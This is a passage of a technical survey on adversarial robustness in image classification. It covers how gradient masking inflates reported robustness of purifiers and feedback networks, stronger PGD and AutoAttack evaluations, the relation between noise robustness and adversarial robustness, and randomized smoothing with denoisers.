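PixelDefend, which purifies images with a different kind of generative model, claimed an accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. The PixelDefend paper considered an attack on the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA lowered accuracy to 9%. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make that classifier more robust. Athalye and colleagues object in general to counting computation as protection, because a defence is no more robust if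 an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

#### Diffusion purifiers from 2022 to 2025

Diffusion purification combines randomness with a long chain of denoising steps. Storing every step for backpropagation takes a lot of memory, so the DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a differential equation numerically. The paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

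Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced this gradient with a more direct one. They approximated the long denoising chain with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and backpropagated through that. When the whole defence fitted in memory, they backpropagated through it exactly. They also tested purifiers whose designers had relied on BPDA, which usually treats a purifier as if it left the image unchanged.

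All figures below are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. GDMP and ADP are two other purifiers based on diffusion or a closely related method, and DISCO is the one trained on pairs of attacked and clean images.

| Purifier | Earlier way of computing the gradient | Accuracy with earlier gradient | Accuracy with direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
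| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

In Chen and Lu's tests, where the attack ignored the purifier, DISCO had 85.33% accuracy. A rough gradient through the purifier cuts this to about half, and an accurate one cuts it to zero. DISCO's generator term may train it to restore images well, but it gives no protection once the attacker takes the purifier into account.

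An inaccurate gradient can make a harmful defence look useful. SODEF appeared to raise a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% when the attack computed gradients with the adjoint method. With the exact gradient, accuracy was 49.28%, lower than without the defence.

Randomness also makes the gradient noisy. Averaging it over 20 runs of DiffPure reduces the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. PGD with this averaging lowered accuracy to the 46.84% in the table, while AutoAttack left it at 63.60%. AutoAttack is therefore not always the harder test, and Lee and Kim recommend averaged PGD for diffusion purifiers.

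DiffPure's 46.84% robust accuracy may still be an overestimate. *ADBM* (2024) judges the 2023 evaluations insufficient, noting that the shortened chain does not give the full gradient and that tests of random defences need enough attack steps and samples. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also describes randomness and the computational demands of full gradients as continuing obstacles to measuring robustness. Even 46.84% is lower than the 51.69% that Jia and colleagues measured for a PGD-trained classifier, though the networks and attacks differ.

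### TRADES under stronger attacks

Robust accuracy does not always collapse under re-evaluation. TRADES had 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original tests with 20-step PGD. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the published network with 100 steps and several losses.

Besides cross-entropy, they used two losses that work directly on the logits. The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

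DLR = −( z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are (5, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.8. Multiplying every logit by 200 leaves the loss at −0.8, so it avoids the problem in the linear example.

| Attack on the TRADES network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
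| PGD with cross-entropy | 55.47% |
| PGD with DLR | 54.39% |
| PGD with the margin loss | 54.21% |
| PGD with all three losses in turn | 53.41% |
| All three in turn, with shrinking steps and five starts | 53.19% |

The robust accuracy originally reported for the published TRADES network was about 3.4 percentage points too high, but most of the robustness is real. TRADES runs its own attack throughout training, and the strongest attack tested on this network still leaves more than half the images correctly classified. This conclusion applies only to the published network, since PGD overestimates the robustness of some other TRADES runs.

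Across 25 robust networks on three datasets, no single loss was always best. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10, where one network had 66.67% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy and 59.69% when the losses alternated. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching losses helps the attack explore more of the allowed range.

#### Work on PGD evaluation from 2026

The choice of attack loss still affects results for recent networks. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For one CIFAR-100 network at 8/255, the results were:

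| APGD version | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.06% | 213 seconds |
| DLR | 39.59% | 216 seconds |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR, with extra starting steps | 38.94% | 215 seconds |
| Targeted, one wrong class after another | 38.81% | 1,241 seconds |

Testing with cross-entropy alone would overstate this network's accuracy by 5 points. The combined attack almost matches the targeted attack in about a sixth of the time. The order of the losses also matters, since starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy left accuracy at 43.01%.

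Targeted attacks can find errors that untargeted ones miss because the closest competing class is not always the easiest to reach. Suppose the correct class leads class B by 1.0 and class C by 1.2. Within the budget, the attacker can reduce the lead over B by at most 0.9 and the lead over C by at most 1.5. An untargeted attack on the margin starts with B, the closest competitor, and may stop making progress with B still 0.1 behind. An attack that targets C succeeds because the budget is enough to overcome the 1.2 lead.

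Another possible check is to examine how the attack progresses. Durgule recorded the loss and gradient direction at every PGD step for the two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks. At a budget of 0.1, their average final losses differed by only 0.05, which is not surprising because their accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At 0.2, their accuracies differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that similar loss curves do not imply similar robustness, but this compares losses at 0.1 with accuracies at 0.2.

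The similarity between successive gradients at the first step averaged 0.76 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained with a budget of 0.2, yet the second network was far more robust at the larger budget. Unstable gradients alone therefore don't show that a network's apparent robustness comes from masking.

### AutoAttack and other checks

AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a weakness in one is less likely to spoil the whole evaluation:

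- APGD with cross-entropy starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows.
- APGD with targeted DLR is unaffected by the scale of the logits and tries several wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square uses only the network's outputs and needs no gradient.

Counting an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it can greatly lower the measured robust accuracy. For example, if two attacks each fool the model on 40% of images, robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but only 20% under both if they fool it on entirely different images.

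AutoAttack is a standard procedure that does not adapt to every defence, so it can miss weaknesses in defences that are random, such as DiffPure, or that contain operations without a useful gradient. Testing these defences also requires an adaptive attack.

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest masking. Each contradicts something that should hold for a properly working attack:

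| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | A many-step attack can search further |
| A transfer or black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the change | The attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random sampling finds errors that PGD misses | PGD should find harmful inputs more easily than chance |
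| A much larger budget does not lower accuracy much | The larger budget includes every smaller change |

These signs can reveal a faulty attack, but their absence does not prove that a defence works, because more steps, more starting points or different losses can still lower the measured accuracy. Researchers therefore need to keep strengthening the attack until accuracy barely falls any further, as happened with TRADES.

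### Applying the checks to CNN-F

CNN-F, the network that regenerates its own features through a feedback loop, shows several of these warning signs. PGD did less damage when it attacked the whole loop (end-to-end) than when it attacked the first pass, even though the end-to-end attack takes more of the defence into account. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. The modified ReLU and pooling operations are not differentiable, so the attack has to approximate their gradients, and the unrolled loop is several times deeper than the original network.

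The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 reveal how much this matters. The last two rows come from tests of other settings:

| CNN-F version | PGD, first pass | PGD, whole loop | SPSA, whole loop | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, last pass | 48.90% | 49.35% | 51.46% | 66.19% |
| Main network, average of passes | 48.72% | 55.02% | 58.83% | 67.09% |
| Regenerating the third block, average | 45.61% | 67.44% | 70.15% | 64.85% |
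| Clean label weight of 0.5, average | 44.60% | 68.76% | 68.80% | 67.53% |

In the last two rows, images transferred from a plain network do more damage than images found by PGD with full access to the loop. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transfer attack, so PGD through the loop is missing many harmful images.

The SPSA results support the same conclusion. Exact gradients gave PGD a 24-point advantage over SPSA on the plain network, but an advantage of at most 4 points against the whole CNN-F loop. SPSA does not need to backpropagate through the awkward operations, and unlike PGD, it did much more damage to the main network when attacking the whole loop than when attacking only the first pass.

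Huang and colleagues suggest choosing a version with high accuracy under the end-to-end attack if the attacker cannot see the intermediate passes. But an attacker who has the network's weights can compute those passes, so this advice applies only when the weights or the intermediate outputs are secret.

The first-pass figures are more credible, but they are also only upper bounds. An attack on the first pass ignores the feedback, which may then correct some of the errors. A stronger attack would account for the feedback with a better approximation of the gradient.

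The published tests include a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack, but not AutoAttack or several attack losses. Until someone runs those tests, CNN-F's 6.6-point lead over the plain network remains uncertain and could even reverse.

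## Robustness to noise and robustness to gradient attacks

A network can keep nearly all its accuracy under heavy random noise and lose it under a much smaller attack, even without gradient masking. The linear classifier on 10,000-pixel images shows why. Each weight is +0.01 or −0.01, so the weights have an L2 norm of 1, and the image has a margin of 1.

Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of

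√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1

The label flips only if the score falls by ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. An attack that moves every pixel by 0.02 in the harmful direction lowers the score by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

The gradient attack lowers the score from 1 to −1 and flips the label every time. It moves the score 20 times as far as the noise does, although its L2 length is only 2 and the noise has a typical length of 10.

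No practical number of noisy samples would reveal this weakness. The noise has to reach about 0.43 per pixel before the prediction flips on even 1% of the samples, and noise that strong would hide much of the image.

The example also shows why a loss on noisy images does little to control robustness to L-infinity attacks. The effect of noise depends on the L2 norm of the weights, while that of an L-infinity attack depends on their L1 norm. Suppose a second classifier uses only 100 of the pixels, with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. Its L2 norm is still 1, so noise affects it exactly as much as the first classifier. But its L1 norm is 10 instead of 100, so an attacker has to change each pixel by 0.1 instead of 0.01 to have the same effect. If the two classifiers have the same margins, training on noisy images does not favor the second, although it is ten times as robust to L-infinity attacks.

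### The square root of the number of pixels

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured noise robustness by choosing a random direction and moving the image along it until the prediction changed. They compared this distance with r, the shortest distance to the decision boundary in any direction. For a linear classifier with d pixels, the random direction needs a length of roughly

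√d · r

In the example, r is 1 and √d is 100, so a perturbation in a typical random direction needs a length of around 100, or a change of about 1 per pixel.

They also studied an attacker who can search for the worst change only among combinations of m random directions. The required length is then about √(d/m) · r. If m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, however many pixels the image has. A mostly random disturbance can therefore do far more damage than pure noise.

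The result holds for a nonlinear classifier if its decision boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness at a point on the boundary by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it. This radius must be at least about 500 times r when m is 1% of d, and more than 50,000 times r for purely random noise on 10,000 pixels.

They tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each, with m between 1/100 and 1/4 of d. The average measured distance was never more than 10% above the prediction. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, it was 4% above at the smallest m. The evidence for purely random noise is weaker, because the two-dimensional slices of the boundary they examined looked flat enough only for m around a thousandth of d.

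*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports the same square-root factor for uniform and Gaussian noise if the linear classifier's weights are chosen at random. This condition matters for L-infinity budgets, as the two small classifiers show. Noise of 1 per pixel typically changes either classifier's score by 1. An attack has the same effect on the first classifier with 0.01 per pixel, 100 times less than the noise, but on the classifier that uses few pixels it needs 0.1 per pixel, only 10 times less.

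### Two measurements of the same boundary

The gap might suggest that noise errors and adversarial examples are unrelated. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue the opposite. Around any image there is a set of inputs that the network misclassifies. Noise robustness depends on how much of the noise falls in this set, and adversarial robustness depends on how close its nearest point is. If the boundary of the set is flat, one measurement determines the other:

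distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the error rate under noise of strength σ, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% gives Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical L2 length of 5.54. The average noisy copy is thus 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error, and this gap can arise without any strange behaviour by the network.

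To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one example, noise of 0.08 caused a panda to be misclassified as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of samples. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an indri error at 0.024, so the rate of noise errors for one class may not show how close the nearest boundary is.

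The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a stronger result. It holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to noisy images instead of clean ones. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. To keep the typical noisy copy at least 0.5 away from any error when σ is 0.1, the noise error rate would have to be below about 3 in 10 million.

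Errors under noise therefore imply that there are adversarial examples nearby, but a model that makes no errors under noise can still be vulnerable to them. In the linear example, noise of 0.1 causes no measurable errors, yet an adversarial change of just over 0.01 per pixel flips the label. A noise test is informative only when the noise is strong enough to cause some errors.

### Training on noise

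If both kinds of error come from the same boundary, training against one should help against the other. The benefit of noise training depends heavily on how strong the noise is.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained their ImageNet network on images with two kinds of random disturbance. One moved each pixel by the full budget in a random direction, and the other added approximately Gaussian noise. The attack in these tests was FGSM:

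| Training images | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 2/255 | FGSM, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.8% | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 32.7% |
| Random normal noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| One-step attack towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 72.5% |

The network did slightly worse with either kind of noise than with none. The normal noise had a standard deviation of half the budget, which was at most 16/255, so the standard deviation was never more than about 0.03 per pixel. In the linear example, noise of that size changes the score by 0.03. The scores are then almost the same as on clean images, so training on the noise should move the boundary very little.

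Training with stronger noise moves the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise of up to 0.4 per pixel moderately improved adversarial robustness. Adversarial training improved it more, but improved robustness to noise less than noise training did.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a classifier against the worst noise they could find. A small generator turns Gaussian noise into another kind of noise and learns to raise the classifier's label loss, while the classifier learns to lower it. This is a min-max problem like adversarial training, but the generator learns one noise distribution for all images instead of a separate perturbation for each.

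The generator in the main version processes each pixel separately and in the same way, so it cannot produce patterns that span several pixels. Half of each training batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to them.

The next table compares ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The second column gives the median L2 length of Gaussian noise needed to change a prediction, and the last two give accuracy under gradient attacks:

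| Training | Gaussian noise needed | L2 attack, 0.12 | L-infinity attack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.5 per pixel | 74.8 | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 136.7 | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Learned noise makes the network 3.5 times as robust to Gaussian noise but adds only 10.5 points under the L-infinity attack. That attack is also tiny, with a budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Compared with plain Gaussian noise, learned noise nearly doubles the amount of noise the network can withstand but does hardly better against either attack.

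The linear classifier suggests why. If the noise in each pixel is independent, with zero mean and the same variance, the standard deviation of the score does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution. An attack raises pixels with negative weights and lowers those with positive weights, which a generator that treats all pixels alike cannot do.

Noise training has a much larger effect in an artificial setting. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a controlled but highly nonlinear visual task and approximated training on unlimited data. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between the classes.

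The amount of data may explain part of the difference from real photographs. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.15 and reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. The network's robustness to noise did not fully generalize to new images, so it could hardly keep adversarial examples far from those images.

### Adversarial training and image corruptions

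Adversarial training improves robustness to noise on CIFAR-10, but its effect on other changes to an image is mixed. The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five severity levels.

Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, ran CIFAR-10-C on CNN-F, the network that regenerates its own features, and on a comparable network without feedback. Here CNN-F had no adversarial training. The comparison network had either ordinary training or adversarial training at one of two budgets:

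| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial, 4/255 | Adversarial, 8/255 | CNN-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.77% | 81.36% | 79.67% | 56.74% |
| Defocus blur | 77.23% | 80.36% | 76.90% | 86.35% |
| Brightness | 91.31% | 85.89% | 79.10% | 91.70% |
| Fog | 80.06% | 62.33% | 56.83% | 89.51% |
| Contrast | 59.85% | 47.40% | 40.44% | 90.13% |
| Average of all 15 | 67.53% | 76.87% | 73.36% | 77.93% |

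Adversarial training at 4/255 nearly doubles accuracy under Gaussian noise, even though training included no noisy images. It also lowers accuracy in fog by 18 points. The general loss of accuracy on easy images cannot explain this drop, because accuracy under brightness changes, the easiest corruption, falls by only 5 points. Doubling the perturbation budget in training further lowers accuracy under fog and contrast changes and does not improve it further under noise.

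CNN-F shows the opposite pattern, improving less under noise and a lot in fog and at low contrast. Machiraju and colleagues credit its ability to reconstruct and correct its features, but like Huang and colleagues, they did not test a version without the reconstruction losses. When they attacked it with APGD, CNN-F matched or beat the adversarially trained networks at small perturbations but fell behind them at 4/255 and 8/255. Its accuracy was at least 3 points lower than in the original tests, which fits the earlier signs that the original attacks were too weak.

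#### Why fog and contrast get worse

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a natural image does. Fog and contrast changes are mainly low-frequency.

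In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both Gaussian noise training and adversarial training made the network much more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest. On random noise containing only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

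Both kinds of training apparently teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure, which fog and low contrast disturb. Ignoring fine detail also lowers accuracy on clean images. One network reached more than 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only high-frequency detail that people can barely see.

Frequency only partly explains robustness to corruptions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog, expecting it to cope better with real fog. Accuracy fell from 96.06% to 90.90% in the mildest fog and from 74.29% to 46.26% in the thickest, although the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Fog has a structure that noise with the same frequencies lacks. Training with AutoAugment, a varied set of ordinary image alterations, worked better, improving robustness to nearly every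 corruption.

#### Lower accuracy on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet, adversarial training seems to hurt robustness to corruption in general. Rusak and colleagues report that average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for one adversarially trained ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152.

Much of this drop probably comes from lower clean accuracy. In the attack tests, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified about 75% of clean images correctly and the adversarially trained one 60.5%. On corrupted images, the ordinary network keeps 52% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one keeps 48%. Training with Gaussian noise barely changed clean accuracy, which was 75.9%, and raised average accuracy on the corruptions other than noise from 42.3% to 47.1%.

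Small differences in the test files can also change the results. Ford and colleagues found that a noise-trained ImageNet network had 57% accuracy when they added the strongest Gaussian noise directly to the images, but 10% on the published files, which contain the same noise but were saved with JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

### Trade-off or failure to carry over

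Noise training and adversarial training both involve a real trade-off, because they make a network less robust to fog and contrast corruptions than an ordinary network. However, on CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly improves robustness to noise. Strong noise training slightly improves robustness to gradient attacks, and weak noise training has little effect on it. Noise robustness mostly doesn't carry over to gradient attacks, but it doesn't generally make a network more vulnerable to them.

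MNIST is an exception in the other direction. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small attacks but handled noise no better than an ordinary network. They explain that this network violates the assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so the network could plausibly remove a limited change by rounding each pixel. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so it pushes some pixels across the rounding threshold.

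These relations make noise a quick first check on a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and the denoiser of Liao and colleagues. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have raised doubts before anyone built an adaptive attack. But a robust network can fail the check, as the MNIST network does, and a network trained on noise passes it whether or not it resists attacks.

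### Generator-based networks tested on both

Two papers from 2018 report that a generator improves robustness to both noise and attacks. Both rely on one-step FGSM attacks.

*AutoGAN* (Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov, 2018) passes each image through an autoencoder and then classifies it with the discriminator of a GAN. The discriminator has two outputs per class, one for original images and one for reconstructed ones, and adds the two probabilities for each class to get the final answer. The only task was to tell threes from sevens in MNIST.

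AutoGAN, trained without attacked images, had up to 89% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 1% for an ordinary network. Under Gaussian noise, it was up to 49 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary classifier.

The attack on AutoGAN used only the discriminator's gradient, and the attacked image went through the autoencoder before classification. The attack therefore did not account for the generator, much like the attacks in early tests of purifiers. Lindqvist and colleagues present this as a strength because, they argue, attackers can reach only the discriminator, but an attacker with the whole model could follow the gradient through both parts. They also report the best result within 50 epochs instead of the final one. The noise result is more reliable because the noise does not depend on any gradient.

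*Bidirectional Learning for Robust Neural Networks* (Pontes-Filho and Liwicki, 2018) uses the same weights to classify images in one direction and generate them in the other. In one version, the generator learns to produce an image from its label, and in the other it learns as part of a GAN to produce one from random numbers. Training either uses both directions throughout or switches to ordinary classification halfway through.

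Some of their largest gains are in the following table. The noise test adds 10% white noise, and FGSM has a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training | Clean | Noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layer | Ordinary | 92.73% | 71.38% | 4.17% |
| | Both directions | 87.81% | 64.19% | 60.14% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 99.21% | 99.06% | 5.08% |
| | Both directions, then ordinary | 98.49% | 97.68% | 95.92% |
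| | Both directions | 98.29% | 94.91% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Ordinary | 71.34% | 70.67% | 17.33% |
| | Both directions, then ordinary | 54.19% | 53.10% | 33.66% |

Accuracy under FGSM rises in every comparison, while accuracy under noise falls. If the boundary had moved away from the images, noise should have become less harmful too, as it does with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The drop in accuracy under noise is therefore a reason to suspect that FGSM failed to find harmful inputs. It isn't proof, because Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network also resists attacks without resisting noise better. A many-step attack could settle the question, but Pontes-Filho and Liwicki didn't run one.

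The result for the network with no hidden layer is not necessarily more convincing. FGSM is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, but this network has ten, and its gradient can vanish if its outputs are close to 0 or 1, as happened when the linear classifier's logits were multiplied by 200. On CIFAR-10, the GAN version gains 16 points under FGSM and loses 17 on clean images.

### Randomized smoothing

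One kind of defence, randomized smoothing, turns robustness to noise into a guarantee against attacks. It builds a new classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs f on every noisy copy, and returns the class f predicts most often.

The guarantee follows from how little a small attack can change the votes. Moving the image by an L2 distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, give the guarantee in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. No attack shorter than R can change the answer of g, where

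R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.32. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, R is 0.58.

For two classes, this is the same expression that Ford and colleagues use to estimate the distance to the nearest error, with μ = 1 − p_A. For g, it gives a guaranteed distance within which the answer cannot change, because voting has smoothed out any bends in the boundary that could bring an error closer. The guarantee covers every attack within R, whether or not the attack uses gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

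Smoothing does not change the linear classifier's predictions, because noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score. The formula then gives R = 1, exactly the margin, for any σ.

In practice, the radius also depends on the number of noisy copies, because p_A has to be estimated from votes. Salman and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.9993, which limits R to 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. Stronger noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

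The guaranteed distances are small compared with typical L-infinity attacks. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. A guaranteed radius of 0.25 covers a change to every value only up to about 1.2/255 each.

#### Choosing a loss for the denoiser

Smoothing is useful only if f classifies noisy images well, and ordinary classifiers do not. One solution is to train f on noisy images with a label term. This training alone gives little protection against strong gradient attacks, but with voting it gives a guarantee.

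Salman and colleagues avoid retraining f by putting a denoiser D in front of it. Unlike the purifiers that adaptive attacks broke, this denoiser does not have to remove an attack. It only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defence itself adds, and the guarantee then applies to the denoiser and classifier together. They compared two losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared pixel error ‖D(x + δ) − x‖², a generator term computed on noisy images.
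- The stability loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output for the denoised image and the label the same classifier gives the clean image. It is a label term, but the labels come from the frozen classifier instead of people.

They also trained some denoisers on the reconstruction loss first and then fine-tuned them on the stability loss.

With full access to a CIFAR-10 classifier, training on the stability loss alone gave the highest certified accuracy, the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, no denoiser was trained on the stability loss alone because of the computation required, but fine-tuning on it did better than training on reconstruction alone. The fine-tuned denoiser gave better guarantees even though it left strange artefacts in the images, which is further evidence that pixel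 error is a poor guide to how well a classifier will handle a denoised image.

Reconstruction did better at small radii, however, when the noise was 0.5 and the denoiser had to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier it could not access during training. A denoiser with weaker noise would be the better choice at those radii anyway. Replacing the classifier's own labels with the true ones made little difference, so the advantage over reconstruction in other cases seems to come from involving the classifier in the loss.

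Training a denoiser takes much longer with the stability loss than with the reconstruction loss. For one CIFAR-10 denoiser, training took 9.8 hours with the stability loss and 0.78 hours with the reconstruction loss. Fine-tuning after reconstruction training added only 0.32 hours.

The next table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius, over all the denoisers and noise levels tested. "Hidden classifier" means that the denoiser trained with substitute classifiers instead of the one it protects:

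| Dataset and defence | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, smoothing only | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, denoiser, hidden classifier | 48% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| ImageNet, denoiser, known classifier | 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ImageNet, classifier trained on noise | 62% | 52% | 39% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing only | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser, hidden classifier | 45% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
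| CIFAR-10, denoiser, known classifier | 56% | 41% | 19% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier trained on noise | 59% | 45% | 21% | 13% |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained with the known classifier comes within 4 points of a classifier trained on noise. On ImageNet, the gap is 12 points at the smallest radius and about 25 at a radius of 1.0. A denoiser can therefore replace noise training on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, the harder dataset.

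Larger radii also lower accuracy on clean images because they require stronger noise. With the known ImageNet classifier, clean accuracy was 67% in the best setting for a radius of 0.25 and 38% in the best setting for 1.0.

The denoisers also worked with four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks Salman and colleagues could only query. They certified 100 images with 100 noisy copies each. With only 100 votes per image, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.37 at σ = 0.25, even if they all agree.

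#### Diffusion models as denoisers

Later work replaced the specially trained denoiser with a diffusion model, a method called diffusion denoised smoothing. A diffusion model already knows how to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so one model can serve every σ. The defence chooses the time step t at which the model's own noise matches the noise in the image. In the notation of the diffusion formula, this means

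σ² = (1 − aₜ) / aₜ

if σ and the model use the same pixel scale. For σ = 0.25, aₜ is 0.94, which is early in the process, when most of the image is still visible.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that denoising over several steps is slower and lets errors accumulate until the result differs substantially from the clean image. The paper addresses covariate shift, a mismatch between a classifier's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. Here, the classifier learned from ordinary images but votes on denoised ones. The guarantee still holds, because it applies to any denoiser and classifier, but every vote lost to the mismatch lowers p_A and shrinks the radius.

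## Which combinations hold up against attacks not used in training

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack algorithm, but only within a limited L2 distance. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on images from a generator whose settings they had adjusted to cause errors. Accuracy was 63.1% on unaltered images, 37.8% after changes to fine detail and 21.7% after changes to style, such as colour or camera viewpoint. The guarantee does not cover these changes, which can be large in every norm and still leave the correct label obvious to a person.

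An attack can differ from the one used in training in three ways:

- It may search the same set of changes with a different algorithm, as when a network trained on PGD faces AutoAttack.
- It may use a different norm or a larger budget.
- It may make another kind of change, such as shifting pixels, altering colours or adding snow.

If a model fails against a new attack algorithm that stays within the training budget, the training attack missed harmful changes within that budget. Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem does not guarantee robustness under other norms or to other kinds of change.

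### Average and worst-case accuracy

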